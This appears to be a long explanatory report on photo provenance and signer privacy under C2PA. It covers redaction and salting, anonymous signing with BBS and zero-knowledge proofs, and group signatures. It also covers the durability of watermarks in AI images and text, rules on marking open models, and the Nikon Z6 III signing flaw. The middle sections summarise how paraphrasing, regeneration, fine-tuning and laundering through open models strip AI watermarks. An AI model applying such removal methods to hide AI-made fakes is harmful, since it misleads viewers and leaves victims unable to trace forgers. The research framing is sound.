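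In May 2017 Reality Winner, who worked for a contractor of the US National Security Agency, printed a classified report on Russian hacking attempts around the 2016 election and mailed it to The Intercept, a news website. The Intercept published scanned pages on 5 June. A security researcher soon decoded the yellow dots in them, which showed the printer's serial number and a time on 9 May. People often tell the story as though the dots had caught her.

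The FBI's affidavit describes a different route to Winner. The Intercept had given the government a copy of the report to verify it. The pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out. The agency checked its records and found that six people had printed the report. It then examined their work computers and found email contact with The Intercept only on Winner's. FBI agents questioned her at home on 3 June, two days before the article appeared, and according to the affidavit she admitted sending the report. In 2018 a court sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

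The affidavit doesn't mention the dots. Someone may still have examined them, since the copy the government received may have shown them too, but the investigators didn't need them. The access records had reduced the anonymity set to six people, and investigators used an ordinary email log to identify the source among them.

The case is therefore weak evidence that embedded marks unmask people, though it strongly suggests that little information is needed to identify someone in a small group. The factory managers also start with six names. They could check door logs, wireless network records or the phones on people's desks before opening a manifest. A signed time or phone model would help them most where those internal records are missing, for instance when the source is a passer-by. The case also suggests that the newsroom should send the managers a description of the picture, not the file,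 when it asks for comment.

### Has a Content Credential exposed anyone?

C2PA's harm table, WITNESS's accounts of its study and Techdirt's article contain no documented case of a provenance record exposing someone. C2PA's evidence consists of analogies, such as data from the dating app Grindr that exposed gay users. McAfee's location came from ordinary metadata, and Winner's identification didn't depend on a mark. Aremu and colleagues also found no real case of tracing through watermarks.

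The lack of reported cases is only slightly reassuring. Few ordinary pictures carry a manifest when they reach the public, and most of the laws are less than two years old. A state that had traced a photographer this way would have no reason to explain its method, and the photographer might never learn which detail had identified them. The evidence shows how provenance records could expose someone, but it is too thin to estimate how many people have been harmed. The risk is still a good reason to change defaults now, when doing so costs software makers little.

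### Does anonymity cost credibility?

People who avoid all these risks by publishing without credentials may be trusted less. C2PA rated two such problems high on all five of its scales. One is the assumption that unsigned media is false, and the other is a two-tier system in which audiences believe large publishers and doubt small ones. Kaye and Dixon also note that missing metadata can lower the trust that C2PA-based systems assign to a file. C2PA tells readers that they shouldn't dismiss content for lacking credentials, because some creators have legitimate reasons not to use them, but readers may not follow that advice.

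Paquin compares the spread of signing to the web's move to HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. Browsers at first marked encrypted sites as secure, and later began to warn users about unencrypted ones. If the same happened with pictures, a missing signature would become a warning instead of a neutral fact. But almost nobody lost anything by adopting HTTPS, because a website can get a certificate for free without publishing its owner's name. A trusted C2PA signature, by contrast, requires a certificate from an approved issuer, and C2PA acknowledges that this may shut out small organisations. C2PA also expects that its tools won't run in pirated software, which many people in poorer countries use.

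For now, a picture without a manifest probably loses little credibility, because genuine pictures so often lack one. Golaszewski and colleagues also advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, which makes it hard to justify distrusting a picture that has no manifest. But officials can try to discredit a picture without a good reason. WITNESS reports that dismissing real footage as fake has become a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents. If most press photographs carried credentials, a factory manager could sound reasonable in doubting the picture of the door because it had none.

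The newsroom can protect the employee by vouching for the picture. It can check the original in private, publish a copy without the earlier manifests, and sign that copy in its own name through an identity assertion. Readers then rely on the newsroom, as they do with anonymous sources, and no published file links the picture to a phone. But the copy lacks the signed history, so readers can't verify any claim by the newsroom that AI only blurred four faces.

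Someone without a newsroom's backing who films a beating in the street and posts it from a new account may reveal their identity by signing the file. If they don't sign it, others may have an excuse to ignore them. WITNESS asks regulators to protect a "right to remain unverified", but a law can only stop platforms and officials from penalising unsigned files, not make viewers believe them.

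## Ways to sign and edit without revealing who did it

Publishing the picture without its earlier manifests protects the employee but loses the signed history. Several techniques are designed to keep more of that history while hiding the people named in it. The simplest, redaction, is already part of the C2PA standard. Google uses another in its phones, and the rest are still prototypes.

### Deleting a statement from a signed record

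Suppose the phone's capture manifest has an assertion containing the location and the phone model. Nobody can change that assertion unnoticed, because its hash is in the claim that the phone signed. But C2PA lets a later program delete it:

1. The program opens the signed photograph as an ingredient of a new manifest.
2. It deletes the assertion from the old manifest. The old claim still contains the assertion's hash, so the phone's signature remains valid.
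3. It lists the deleted assertion's address in the new claim. C2PA strongly recommends adding a "redacted" entry to the list of actions as well.
4. It signs the new manifest, which can be an update manifest if the pixels haven't changed.

The address includes the assertion's label, so readers can see whether somebody removed a preview or camera metadata and judge whether that was reasonable. A code example in Adobe's *c2pa 0.83.0* (2026), an open-source toolkit for C2PA files, removes a photograph's coordinates this way and gives the reason as personal information being present. The file still validates as trusted. But a program can redact only whole assertions, and the coordinates share one with the camera's make and model, so it removes those as well.

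C2PA does not allow redaction of the hard binding, which validators need to check the file's integrity, or the list of actions, which it considers essential to the history. If the blurring tool wrote a time into an action entry, that time has to stay. The newsroom may remove the preview that shows the four faces and any name in an identity assertion. It may also remove the blurring manifest's ingredient assertion, which points to the original photograph. In that case it must remove the whole capture manifest, including the phone's certificate, unless something else in the file refers to that manifest. Readers would still see the blur and the crop, but would lose the signed evidence that a camera took the picture.

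Whoever redacts has to sign the new manifest, so the newsroom is better placed to redact than the employee. C2PA suggests that creators can keep a full record for internal use and distribute a redacted one. It also allows encrypted assertions, which only people with the key can read. Both options preserve the information, so someone with legal power over the newsroom can demand the full record or the key.

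### Can someone guess what the newsroom removed?

Redaction leaves the hash of the deleted data in the public file. Nobody can compute the data from the hash, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches.

Suppose the deleted assertion held only the position, the phone model and the time, and the managers know somebody took the picture on their site during an eight-hour night shift. If the phone records coordinates in steps of two metres, a site 200 metres square has 10,000 possible positions. With 1,000 phone models and 28,800 seconds in the shift, there are 288 billion combinations. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second would try them all in about five minutes. The match would give the managers the phone model and the exact second. Extra fields, such as exposure settings, would make guessing slower, but knowing the place and the shift greatly reduces the number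 of combinations the managers have to try.

A program can defend against this guessing by adding random data, called salt, before hashing. C2PA defines a salt of 16 or 32 bytes. Even 16 bytes have 2¹²⁸ possible values, too many to try, so someone who doesn't know the salt can't confirm a correct guess. The salt is optional, and the phone has to add it before signing because the newsroom can't add it later. Adobe's *c2pa 0.84.0*, the next version of the toolkit, includes a salt generator that produces 16 bytes by default.

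A program can redact an assertion by deleting it completely, or by keeping the labelled container and replacing the contents with zeros. A program that follows C2PA's rule for the second method literally would leave the salt in the file, because the salt is in the container's description and the rule replaces only the contents. The managers could then use the salt to test their guesses. Deleting the whole assertion avoids this.

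### Why a certificate always leads back to its issuer

Redaction applies only to assertions. The signer's certificate is in the signature, and it stays for as long as the manifest does.

An X.509 certificate contains a serial number, a public key and validity dates. The issuer signs all of these together, so it has seen every byte of the certificate before anyone uses it. C2PA requires each signature to carry exactly one such credential, complete and readable, because validators need the public key. The issuer can therefore take the certificate from a signed file and look it up in its records. This works even if the certificate omits the person's name, because the serial number is enough to find it.

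The issuer could delete its records, but outsiders couldn't verify that it had. A more private credential inside the manifest doesn't solve the problem either. Paquin points out in an early draft, *C2PA Signer Privacy*, that even if an identity assertion hides who someone is, the ordinary X.509 signature around it can still identify them.

### Four ways to hide the signer

In March 2026 Paquin, a cryptography specialist at Microsoft Research, compared four strategies. The table adds whether the signer can show an affiliation.

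| Strategy | Can outsiders link two files by one signer? | Can the issuer trace the signer? | Can the signer show an affiliation? | Does it fit the present specification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed pseudonymous certificate | Yes, deliberately | There is no issuer | No | Yes |
| One-use certificates | No | Yes | Yes, if the organisation is the issuer | Yes |
| BBS signatures | No | No | Yes | No |
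| Zero-knowledge proof over X.509 | No | No | Yes, through the issuer | Signing does, the anonymised file doesn't |

**Pseudonymous certificates.** Anyone can create a key and sign a certificate for it. An anonymous street artist could use the same certificate for years, letting admirers recognise new work without learning the artist's name. But a self-signed certificate proves only that the signer holds a key, and validators don't trust it unless the user adds it. *Web Domain Trust Anchor proposal* (Paquin) describes a way to publish the certificate on a website for comparison, which the artist could use. Each check then sends a request to that website, which can record who is checking. This would do little for the factory employee, who needs to sign one picture and has no reputation under a pseudonym.

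**One-use certificates.** Google's Pixel 10 uses a new key and certificate for every photograph. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains how Google avoids tying the certificates to people. Before certifying a key, Google has to know that the request comes from a genuine phone running the genuine camera app. The phone's security hardware proves what the device is, and Google never asks for an account. The usual method, making the user sign in, would leave a record connecting the user's account to the certificates.

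Lynch and Hanna say users need not fear that Google could link their images to them. But Google receives every request for a certificate, so this promise depends on its policy of not logging network addresses or other details that could identify a user. A government could order Google to start logging, and the files would look the same.

The EU's planned digital identity wallet faces the same problem. In slides for a cryptography workshop, Lehmann notes that giving each user a batch of one-time credentials stops services from linking their records of the same user, but doesn't stop the issuer and a service from doing so together. She lists preventing this as impossible with ordinary signatures.

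A news agency could issue one-use certificates to its own photographers, which would show that a picture came from one of them. But the agency could then identify the photographer, which the agency in Paquin's example wants to avoid.

With **BBS signatures**, the issuer signs a list of facts about a person, such as name, employer and role. For each picture, the person chooses which facts to disclose and computes a new proof of having a valid signature on such a list. The proof is tied to the picture's hash, so nobody can move it to another picture. It doesn't contain the issuer's signature and looks different each time. The issuer knows whom it gave credentials to, but can't tell which of them signed a given picture. According to *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2025), each proof reveals only the facts the person chose to disclose.

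BBS isn't on C2PA's list of permitted signature algorithms, so this strategy requires a change to the specification. The strategy also needs protection against people copying or lending their credentials. IETF's *ECDSA-PoP* (2026), a July draft from the internet's main standards body, partly addresses this by describing how to prove possession of an ordinary signature of the kind many devices already produce, so that a BBS credential can be bound to one device.

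**Zero-knowledge proofs over X.509.** A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The employee's phone would sign the photograph in the normal way. Before publication, a program would replace the signature and certificate with a proof of three statements:

- Nobody has changed the file since the phone signed it.
- The signer's certificate was in force when the program anonymised the file.
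- The certificate came from a trusted issuer, which the program can either name or hide among a group of issuers.

Unlike BBS, this method works with the keys and certificates that phones already have, and a newsroom can apply it after receiving a file. Paquin has built prototypes of both and was to present them in a May 2026 NorthSec talk, *Doxxing-proof authentic digital media*. Existing validators can't check the anonymised file or recognise it as properly signed, because it uses a non-standard signature format and a custom assertion.

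Hiding the serial number also prevents readers from checking whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, and Paquin's three statements don't cover revocation. The program could add a proof that the certificate wasn't on the issuer's revocation list on the day it made the proof. But if the issuer later discovers that somebody has stolen the key, readers can't tell which anonymised pictures the thief signed, so they would have to trust all of that issuer's anonymised pictures or none of them.

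*Speranza* (2023) describes a related scheme for software developers, in which certificates contain a commitment to a developer's identity instead of a name. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. The public ownership record of a package also contains a commitment, and the developer publishes a zero-knowledge proof that both commitments hold the same identity. Users learn that the authorised person signed the package, but not who that is. A newsroom could keep a similar public list of commitments to its photographers' identities.

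The factory employee's most convincing credential would be a certificate from the employer, since it would show readers that the picture came from inside. Paquin describes a similar scenario, in which a whistleblower signs recordings with a corporate identity and even the employer cannot tell who signed. BBS or a proof over X.509 could achieve this, but the whistleblower would depend on the company for the credential. The factory could refuse to issue certificates, or it could issue one to an outsider and then use a fake picture with a valid proof to discredit the real one.

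### Proving roughly where a photograph was taken

Redaction hides a location completely, though sometimes readers need to know the approximate area. In August 2026 Awan and Collomosse (2026), in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposed replacing the deleted assertion with a proof about it. They call this soft redaction, and it has four steps:

1. Somebody who handles the file, such as the newsroom, reads the hidden value from the camera-signed manifest.
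2. That person's program generates a zero-knowledge proof that the value meets a chosen condition.
3. The program redacts the assertion and leaves its hash in the signed claim.
4. It attaches the proof as a new assertion in an update manifest.

For a location, the condition is that the photograph was taken within a distance R of a public reference point. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the latitudes of the two points, Δφ and Δλ the differences in latitude and longitude, and E the Earth's radius. The exact distance comes from the haversine formula, whose last steps are a square root and an arcsine. The proof skips these by comparing an intermediate quantity with a limit that anyone can calculate:

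sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) ≤ sin²(R/2E)

Such proof systems handle only addition and multiplication, so Awan and Collomosse replace the sines and cosines with polynomials. This introduces small errors, and they set the limit to allow for the expected error.

Suppose the factory's owner has four similar plants near one town, each with six people on the night shift. The newsroom wants to show that the chained door is in the district without revealing which plant it is in. In invented coordinates, the town hall is at 52.000° north and 5.000° east, and the phone recorded 52.050° and 5.060°. The newsroom chooses a radius of 10 km. The left-hand side is 2.94 × 10⁻⁷ and the limit is 6.16 × 10⁻⁷, so the condition holds. Readers learn that the photograph was taken within 10 km of the town hall, but not the distance, 6.9 km, or the direction. If the picture shows nothing that distinguishes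 the plants, the anonymity set grows from six people to 24.

The proof in the prototype has 334 constraints, which are equations that the hidden numbers must satisfy. On a powerful laptop, it took 0.64 seconds on average to generate and 222 milliseconds to check, and it adds 768 bytes to the file. Awan and Collomosse tested the accuracy on 20,000 random pairs of points. The table shows the error that 99% of the pairs stayed within, both for their method and for a simpler formula that treats the ground as flat.

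| Scale | Prototype's method | Flat-ground formula |
|---|---|---|
| City, 50 km | 36 m | 0.2 m |
| Region, 300 km | 214 m | 51 m |
| Country, 1,500 km | 1.1 km | 7.8 km |
| Continent, 8,000 km | 7.6 km | 3,173 km |

The flat-ground formula would be better for a 10 km circle, and its proof needs only 73 constraints. The prototype's method is better for claims about a country or a continent.

The proof system, PLONK, was a compromise. The alternative Groth16 gave smaller proofs but needs a new setup ceremony for every type of condition, and anyone who secretly kept the random numbers from a ceremony could forge proofs. PLONK needs one ceremony for all conditions up to a certain size. Bulletproofs need no ceremony, but their proofs took about 1.5 seconds to check even for the flat-ground formula.

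The weak point is the connection between the proof and the phone's signature. Awan and Collomosse say that the hash left in the claim binds the two. But in their formal definition, the proof shows only that a value inside a commitment meets the condition, and they don't describe any step that compares this value with the hash. That step would have to compute SHA-256 inside the proof, which normally takes tens of thousands of constraints, far more than 334. Without it, a dishonest newsroom could put any coordinates it liked into the commitment and produce a proof that passes. Readers would then be relying on the newsroom's signature, and the proof would give them no more assurance than if the newsroom had written "within 10 km of the town hall" in a caption.

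Adding the comparison looks possible but slow. With the same software, Awan and Collomosse needed 87 seconds for a proof with about 4,100 constraints, so a complete location proof might take many minutes on a laptop unless the software improves. The reported speeds show only that the distance calculation is practical.

Awan and Collomosse also acknowledge that if a service answered any question of the form "was it within this distance of that point?", someone could close in on the location by asking repeatedly. About 22 well-chosen questions would narrow the 10 km circle to a square 10 metres wide. The newsroom should therefore publish one proof with a fixed radius and refuse further requests. The phone would also need to have salted the assertion, because the published circle narrows the range of locations someone would have to guess.

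The same technique works for fingerprints. A plain fingerprint in a public manifest helps detect a transplanted watermark, but it also lets people link manifests for the same picture. Awan and Collomosse hide the stored fingerprint and prove only that it is close to the fingerprint of the copy a reader is checking. In a test on 2,000 transplanted watermarks, the comparison rejected all of them with the best of four fingerprinting methods and 21% with the worst. But a server that knows the hidden fingerprint has to generate a new proof for each check, so it learns what the reader is looking at.

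The prototype handles only conditions on distance. Awan and Collomosse leave conditions on time for later work, although a proof that the picture was taken in a certain week would be more useful to the newsroom than a proof about where it was taken.

### Proving that an edit was harmless

A crop breaks the hard binding, so the public can't check the cropped picture against the phone's signature. Zero-knowledge proofs could solve this problem. According to Awan and Collomosse, two systems called ZK-IMG and VerITAS can prove that a published image came from a camera-signed original through a few permitted operations, such as cropping, rotating or changing the brightness, without revealing the original. For the newsroom's crop, the proof would show that the phone signed the hash of a hidden picture, and that cutting a certain strip from that picture's left side gives exactly the published picture.

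The employee's edit is harder to prove, because an AI blur doesn't follow a short, fixed rule that a proof can easily repeat. Black rectangles would be easier, since a proof could show that every pixel outside four rectangles is identical to the signed original. This would be better evidence about the door than the blurring tool's own list of edits, because readers wouldn't have to trust the AI company. The forger couldn't produce such a proof for the picture with the injured worker, as the worker's body would have to fit inside the permitted rectangles. The newsroom could also delete the original once it had the proof, leaving no unblurred faces for anyone to seize.

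This would be difficult with files from today's phones. C2PA's hard binding covers the bytes of the compressed file, so a proof about pixels would have to include both the decompression and the hash, for millions of pixels. The proof must also hide the phone's certificate, which the managers could otherwise use to trace the picture.

### What stays visible

Cryptography can hide the provenance record but not what the picture shows. The managers may recognise the door, and the camera angle shows where the photographer stood, which may be beside one particular press. The four colleagues are still visible, in their own clothes and at their own machines. In the whistleblower scenario, the voices on the recordings may be enough to identify people. Experts can also sometimes match a photograph to a camera by its sensor's noise pattern, whatever the certificate reveals.

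A proof of membership also gives little anonymity when the group is small. Perhaps 300 people have a staff certificate, but the picture narrows the group to those who were in the press hall that night. The employee can reveal too much by mistake when choosing what to disclose, because each fact disclosed to gain credibility narrows the group further. If 40 people work in the press hall and one in ten is a trained safety representative, an employee who discloses both facts is one of four people.

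Network traffic can reveal information that the file leaves out. The phone has to request certificates, someone has to send the picture to the newsroom, and readers may contact a server to check it. The Pixel 10 avoids some of this traffic by using a secure clock to create its own time-stamps, even offline, instead of requesting them from an outside authority. C2PA also describes an attack in which someone hides a banned image, whose manifest is stored remotely, as an ingredient of a harmless one. Checking the harmless picture then triggers a remote lookup that makes the reader appear to have viewed the banned one. C2PA doesn't guarantee that personal information will stay confidential.

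### Should a court be able to lift the anonymity?

Nobody can hold a signer responsible if they can't trace the signer. A forger could use a genuine phone to photograph a fake picture on a screen, anonymise the signature and publish the photo with a valid proof. If the forger did this fifty times, no one could tell that the same phone had signed all fifty photos, and the issuer wouldn't know which certificate to revoke. The victim of a fake couldn't identify anyone to sue.

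Group signatures, which cryptographers have had since the early 1990s, are a possible answer. Any member of a group can sign on its behalf, and outsiders can't tell which member did, but an appointed opener has a key that reveals the signer. For pictures, the phone could encrypt the signer's identity so that only the opener could read it, and prove in zero knowledge that the encrypted identity is correct. The opener would act only on a court order.

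This approach has advantages over putting an account number in every file. Companies, employers and strangers would not learn who signed a file, and a judge would have to approve each disclosure. The victim of a fake nude could find out who had signed it without persuading a platform to hand over a name. The approach would also discourage people from abusing a trusted credential.

But the scheme recreates the danger for the people it was meant to protect. Just as a news agency that can identify its photographer can be forced to do so, an opener can be forced to identify every signer. Requiring a court order is a weak safeguard in a country where the courts follow the government, and a law against "disinformation" could make the order legal. Unlike a log, which expires, an encrypted identity lasts as long as any copy of the file. If the opener's key leaks in ten years, it will expose the identity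 of everyone who ever signed, including people who relied on a government that has since fallen.

Splitting the key among several openers helps protect it against theft and against pressure on any one of them. As an invented example, if any three of five organisations must cooperate, and each has an independent 10% chance of having its share stolen or extorted, the chance of losing at least three shares is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single opener. The improvement depends on the risks being independent, and five organisations in one country can all receive the same order. Spreading them across countries makes such an order harder to enforce, but it also slows the victim's legitimate request.

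A key that reveals signers' identities also works only on people who signed. The forger at home, who signs nothing, would be unaffected, while the employee, who signed to make the picture credible, would have left an encrypted name in it. The argument for such a key is stronger for hosted AI tools, where a user's output may do harm whether or not anyone believes it. But there the provider can identify the user from a log instead, with a judge deciding who may see it, and the log can be deleted after a set time.

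Photographers can accept some responsibility without leaving a name that anyone can uncover. Kalos and Bernstein note that some applications need the checker to recognise a returning signer, and their extension of BBS allows this for one checker at a time. A newsroom could notice that the source of a false picture had also sent four others and reject all five, but a second newsroom couldn't link that source to any of its own. A wronged person can also sue the newsroom that publishes the picture under its own signature. For the picture of the door, this puts responsibility on an organisation that chose to publish and can defend itself in court, and no file needs to contain the employee's name.

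## Open models, removed marks and forged records

A forger working at home has no signature to hide. They save the published picture, select the floor in front of the door and prompt an open-weight model to add an injured worker there. The model converts the picture into a compressed internal form, changes the selected part to fit the request and converts the result back into pixels. The program then saves a new file.

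This one step breaks every kind of record. The new pixels don't match the newsroom's hard binding, and the forger's program lacks a certificate from a listed issuer for signing a new manifest. No company receives the request, so none can log it. The person running the program can skip any watermarking step it includes.

A signature made on an ordinary home computer would prove little. Young and colleagues point out that the owner can replace or alter any program on the machine, including one that writes manifests. Security chips can stop the owner from copying a signing key, but they do much less to stop another program from using it.

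### Generator, middle step or laundering tool

What investigators can still find depends on where the open model enters the picture's history.

| Role of the open model | What the file carries | What exists elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| First generator | Nothing | The platform's log of the post |
| Middle step | Perhaps a watermark from an earlier tool | The earlier picture and its manifests, and the platform's log |
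| Laundering tool | Nothing, if the laundering worked | The hosted provider's log of the original request, and the platform's log |

If the forger had invented the whole scene from a written description, there would have been no record to remove.

In the factory case, the open model is a middle step. The phone, the blurring tool and the newsroom's program all recorded their work before the forger's edit. Anyone who finds the newsroom's version can see that the worker isn't in it, but the earlier records don't show who added the worker.

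Laundering an image protects an offender less than making it with an open model from the start, because the company whose tool made the original may still have the request in its log. Suppose someone makes a fake nude of a neighbour on a company's server, then has an open model redraw it almost unchanged to remove the company's mark. The file no longer shows which company to ask, but if the police identify a suspect in some other way, they can ask for that person's account records.

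### How well marks survive AI editing

Image models rebuild a picture instead of copying its pixels, so they tend to remove faint patterns added to a finished image. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues that regenerating an image with AI can remove invisible pixel-level marks.

A diffusion model, the most common type of image generator, starts from random noise and refines it into a picture. A provider can hide a watermark in the starting noise as a pattern, which a detector can later look for by estimating that noise from the finished picture. Some methods can also add such a watermark to an existing picture.

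In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested eight watermarks of this kind with five AI editing methods. They used 100 captions and five categories of edit, such as swapping an object or changing the style, none of them meant to remove the marks. They then applied seven distortions, such as blurring and JPEG compression, separately to each edited picture. They aimed for a 1% false-positive rate.

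| Watermark | Detected after the AI edit | Detected after the edit and one distortion, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark, Gaussian Shading | 100% | At least 99% |

After five edits in a row, detection of Tree-Ring had fallen from 98% to 6%, while detection of five other marks remained at 100%.

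ZoDiac is the closest match to the blurring tool because it can mark an existing picture, and its mark usually survived both the edit and the distortion. If the tool's mark were as durable and contained an account number, the forged picture would probably still lead to the employee.

Watermarks survive ordinary edits much more easily than attacks. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports that an attack by Müller and colleagues, which can work with one leaked marked image, defeated Gaussian Shading, ZoDiac and two other methods. The detectors' AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation of marked and unmarked images and 0.5 for guessing, fell below 0.1. The detectors therefore usually rated the attacked images as less likely to carry a mark than images that never had one.

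### Paraphrased text

Watermarks are easier to remove from text than from pictures, because a second language model can reword the text and keep its meaning. *SAMark* (2026) compares several text watermarks before and after two kinds of paragraph-level paraphrase. The table shows the lowest of the three detection scores reported for each test.

| Text watermark | Before | After the two paraphrases |
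|---|---|---|
| KGW | 100% | 78% and 29% |
| SynthID-Text | 99% | 44% and 25% |
| SAMark | 95% | 79% and 77% |

SAMark is the paper's own method, so an independent test might be less favourable. The results still suggest that watermarks designed to survive paraphrase can do much better than the best-known ones.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, paraphrased the watermarked texts, the detector found the mark in 35% of those from one model and 57% of those from another. It flagged at most 1.1% of texts without the mark that were paraphrased in the same way. The paraphrases kept much of the original meaning. They scored 0.63 against their originals on a similarity scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1, while two separate answers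 to the same prompt scored 0.13.

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, report an even worse result. Paraphrasing removed every KGW and Unigram mark that their detectors had found, and 58 of 59 SynthID marks. But the study used only 30 marked texts per method, and the detectors missed 70% to 83% of them before paraphrasing. Other tests detect marks in far more unaltered text, so the setup was probably unfavourable to the watermarks. They also tested an open-source version of SynthID with their own settings, not Google's production system.

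Tamim and Khan's results on human-written text matter more for tracing. The SynthID detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human-written texts as AI-generated. They also assessed the three methods against the five Daubert criteria, which US federal courts use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. These include a known error rate and accepted standards. No method met more than two of the criteria.

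### Marks built into open weights

A company that runs its own model can add a watermark as the model picks each word. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that this fails for a downloaded model because the user chooses the program that picks the words and can omit the marking step. The developer therefore has to train the watermark into the model before releasing it.

The usual method is distillation. A "teacher" model generates watermarked text, for example by favouring KGW's green tokens, and a "student" model learns to imitate it. If the training works, the student favours the green tokens without a separate watermarking program. The developer releases the student and keeps the detector private.

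A stronger mark is easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text. When Xue and colleagues doubled the strength of a KGW mark, the detector's AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.99, but perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is according to another language model, rose from 4.1 to 5.0.

Users also often change open models by fine-tuning them (training them further on their own examples), compressing them to run on cheaper hardware, or merging several into one. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) measured how ordinary fine-tuning affects a distilled mark. *MarkTune* (2025) tested a different method against three other changes. Both used a 1% false-positive rate.

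| Change to the model | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Scharff and colleagues) | About 98% | 15–25% in the subject or language of the new training, 28–40% elsewhere |
| Storing the weights at lower precision (*MarkTune*) | 96% | 75% |
| Removing a fifth of the weights (*MarkTune*) | 96% | 84% |
| Merging with another model (*MarkTune*) | 96% | 58% |

People can make any of these changes without meaning to remove the watermark. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write better German, for example, may erase most of the watermark from its German text without knowing it was there.

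Researchers are making the marks more durable. Scharff and colleagues blend the model with its unmarked original at each training step and train the blend to produce the mark. With one merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Xue and colleagues trained their model against the changes most likely to erase its mark. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, their detector found 37% of the marked texts, compared with 23% for the best earlier method, but at a looser false-positive rate of 5%. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that its mark stays easy to detect after compression, but that after fine-tuning on instructions, a mark can remain strong in general text and weaken in the answers people ask for.

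Even a perfectly durable mark of this kind would only show which model wrote the text. Everyone who downloads the model gets the same weights, so the mark can't distinguish the forger from any other user, and there is no log to consult. A separate mark for each download could distinguish them, but developers would have to register everyone who downloads a model, and people could still pass on their copies.

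When content has no mark, investigators have to rely on detectors that classify the content itself as AI-made or not. Young and colleagues estimate that their company's detectors are about 95% accurate on pictures that come from known generators and haven't been altered to evade detection. They cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult tests. Even 95% accuracy is too low for accusing individuals. If one picture in twenty is synthetic and the detector is right 95% of the time on both real and synthetic pictures, half of the pictures it flags will be real.

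### What the law asks of open models

The EU's AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not from the marking duty in Article 50. But that duty applies to providers of AI systems, and a set of weights on its own is a model, not a system. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reports that the first draft of the Code of Practice would have imposed firm obligations on signatories that provide models. The final text only encourages them to build in marks, which fits the wording of Article 50.

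The European Commission's Code is also lenient about removal. For systems and models under free and open-source licences, a note in the documentation is enough, and the Code says this does not affect the open nature of the licence. It also excuses signatories from keeping signing keys secure where the setting doesn't allow it, such as in programs that run on the user's own computer.

WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* asked for rules requiring developers to mark models during training, people who fine-tune them to preserve the marks where technically feasible, and hosting sites to make sure that the models they distribute keep or receive appropriate marks. WITNESS argued that without these duties, someone who uses open weights privately has no obligation at any stage. It acknowledged that aggressive fine-tuning and merging can defeat the marks, but argued that they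 still create some friction.

Open-source developers had objected to the draft measure mainly because they doubted it was feasible, according to WITNESS, which called the objections legitimate and wanted implementation guidance to address them. The figures on fine-tuning support the objections. The duty on hosting sites would be especially hard to meet. Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. To check whether a merged model still carries its mark, the site would need the original developer's detector, which Xue and colleagues assume stays private. It would also have to decide whether a mark that appears in a quarter of texts still counts. To add a missing mark, the site would have to retrain somebody else's model.

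An open-source licence lets anyone change the software and share the result, and a ban on changing one feature would take away part of that freedom. People who damaged a mark by accident would also be breaking the law. The ban would be hard to enforce, since it couldn't reach copies that people have already downloaded or developers in countries without such a law.

A duty on developers to add marks is easier to defend than duties on the people who modify or host their models. It would cover people who download a model and use it unchanged, and detection works well in that case. Users would also lose little anonymity, because a popular model has a very large anonymity set. But developers are unlikely to add marks unless they have to. Fábrega and colleagues note that marking rarely serves a provider's commercial interests, and that OpenAI reportedly decided against watermarking ChatGPT's text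 in 2024 partly because usage might fall.

California regulates both licences and hosting sites. A large provider that licenses its AI system to another company must require that company by contract to keep the marking function. If the provider learns that the licensee has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. These terms could work with a business customer, but under an open licence the provider usually doesn't know who the users are. Common open licences such as Apache 2.0 are also irrevocable, so a provider that uses one may be unable to comply.

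From 1 January 2027, hosting sites may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that doesn't put permanent or extraordinarily hard-to-remove disclosures in its output. The word "knowingly" limits the rule, because a site that never tests uploaded systems may not know which ones break it. The act doesn't cover text, so most research on marked language models has no bearing on it. Young and colleagues consider truly permanent disclosures technically infeasible. The act requires them from providers only as far as is feasible, so courts may have to decide how good an open model's mark must be.

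The European rules also leave open who is liable if someone removes a provider's robust marks from a deepfake and spreads it widely, a question Slaughter and May raises. The provider may have done everything the Code requires, and the platform may have received a file with no mark to read.

### A genuine camera signature on a false picture

A forged record can do more harm than a missing one because it gives a false picture a history that people trust. In the best-documented case, Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image.

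On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let the Z6 III sign pictures under C2PA. Nikon confirmed a technical issue on 4 September and suspended the service, according to its email to users, which appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* (2025). PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a later example in which the signed file was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image. The camera signed a false statement with its own key, without anyone breaking the cryptography or stealing a key.

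PetaPixel reports that suspending the service stopped new users from installing certificates, but photographers who already had one could keep signing as long as they didn't connect the camera to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

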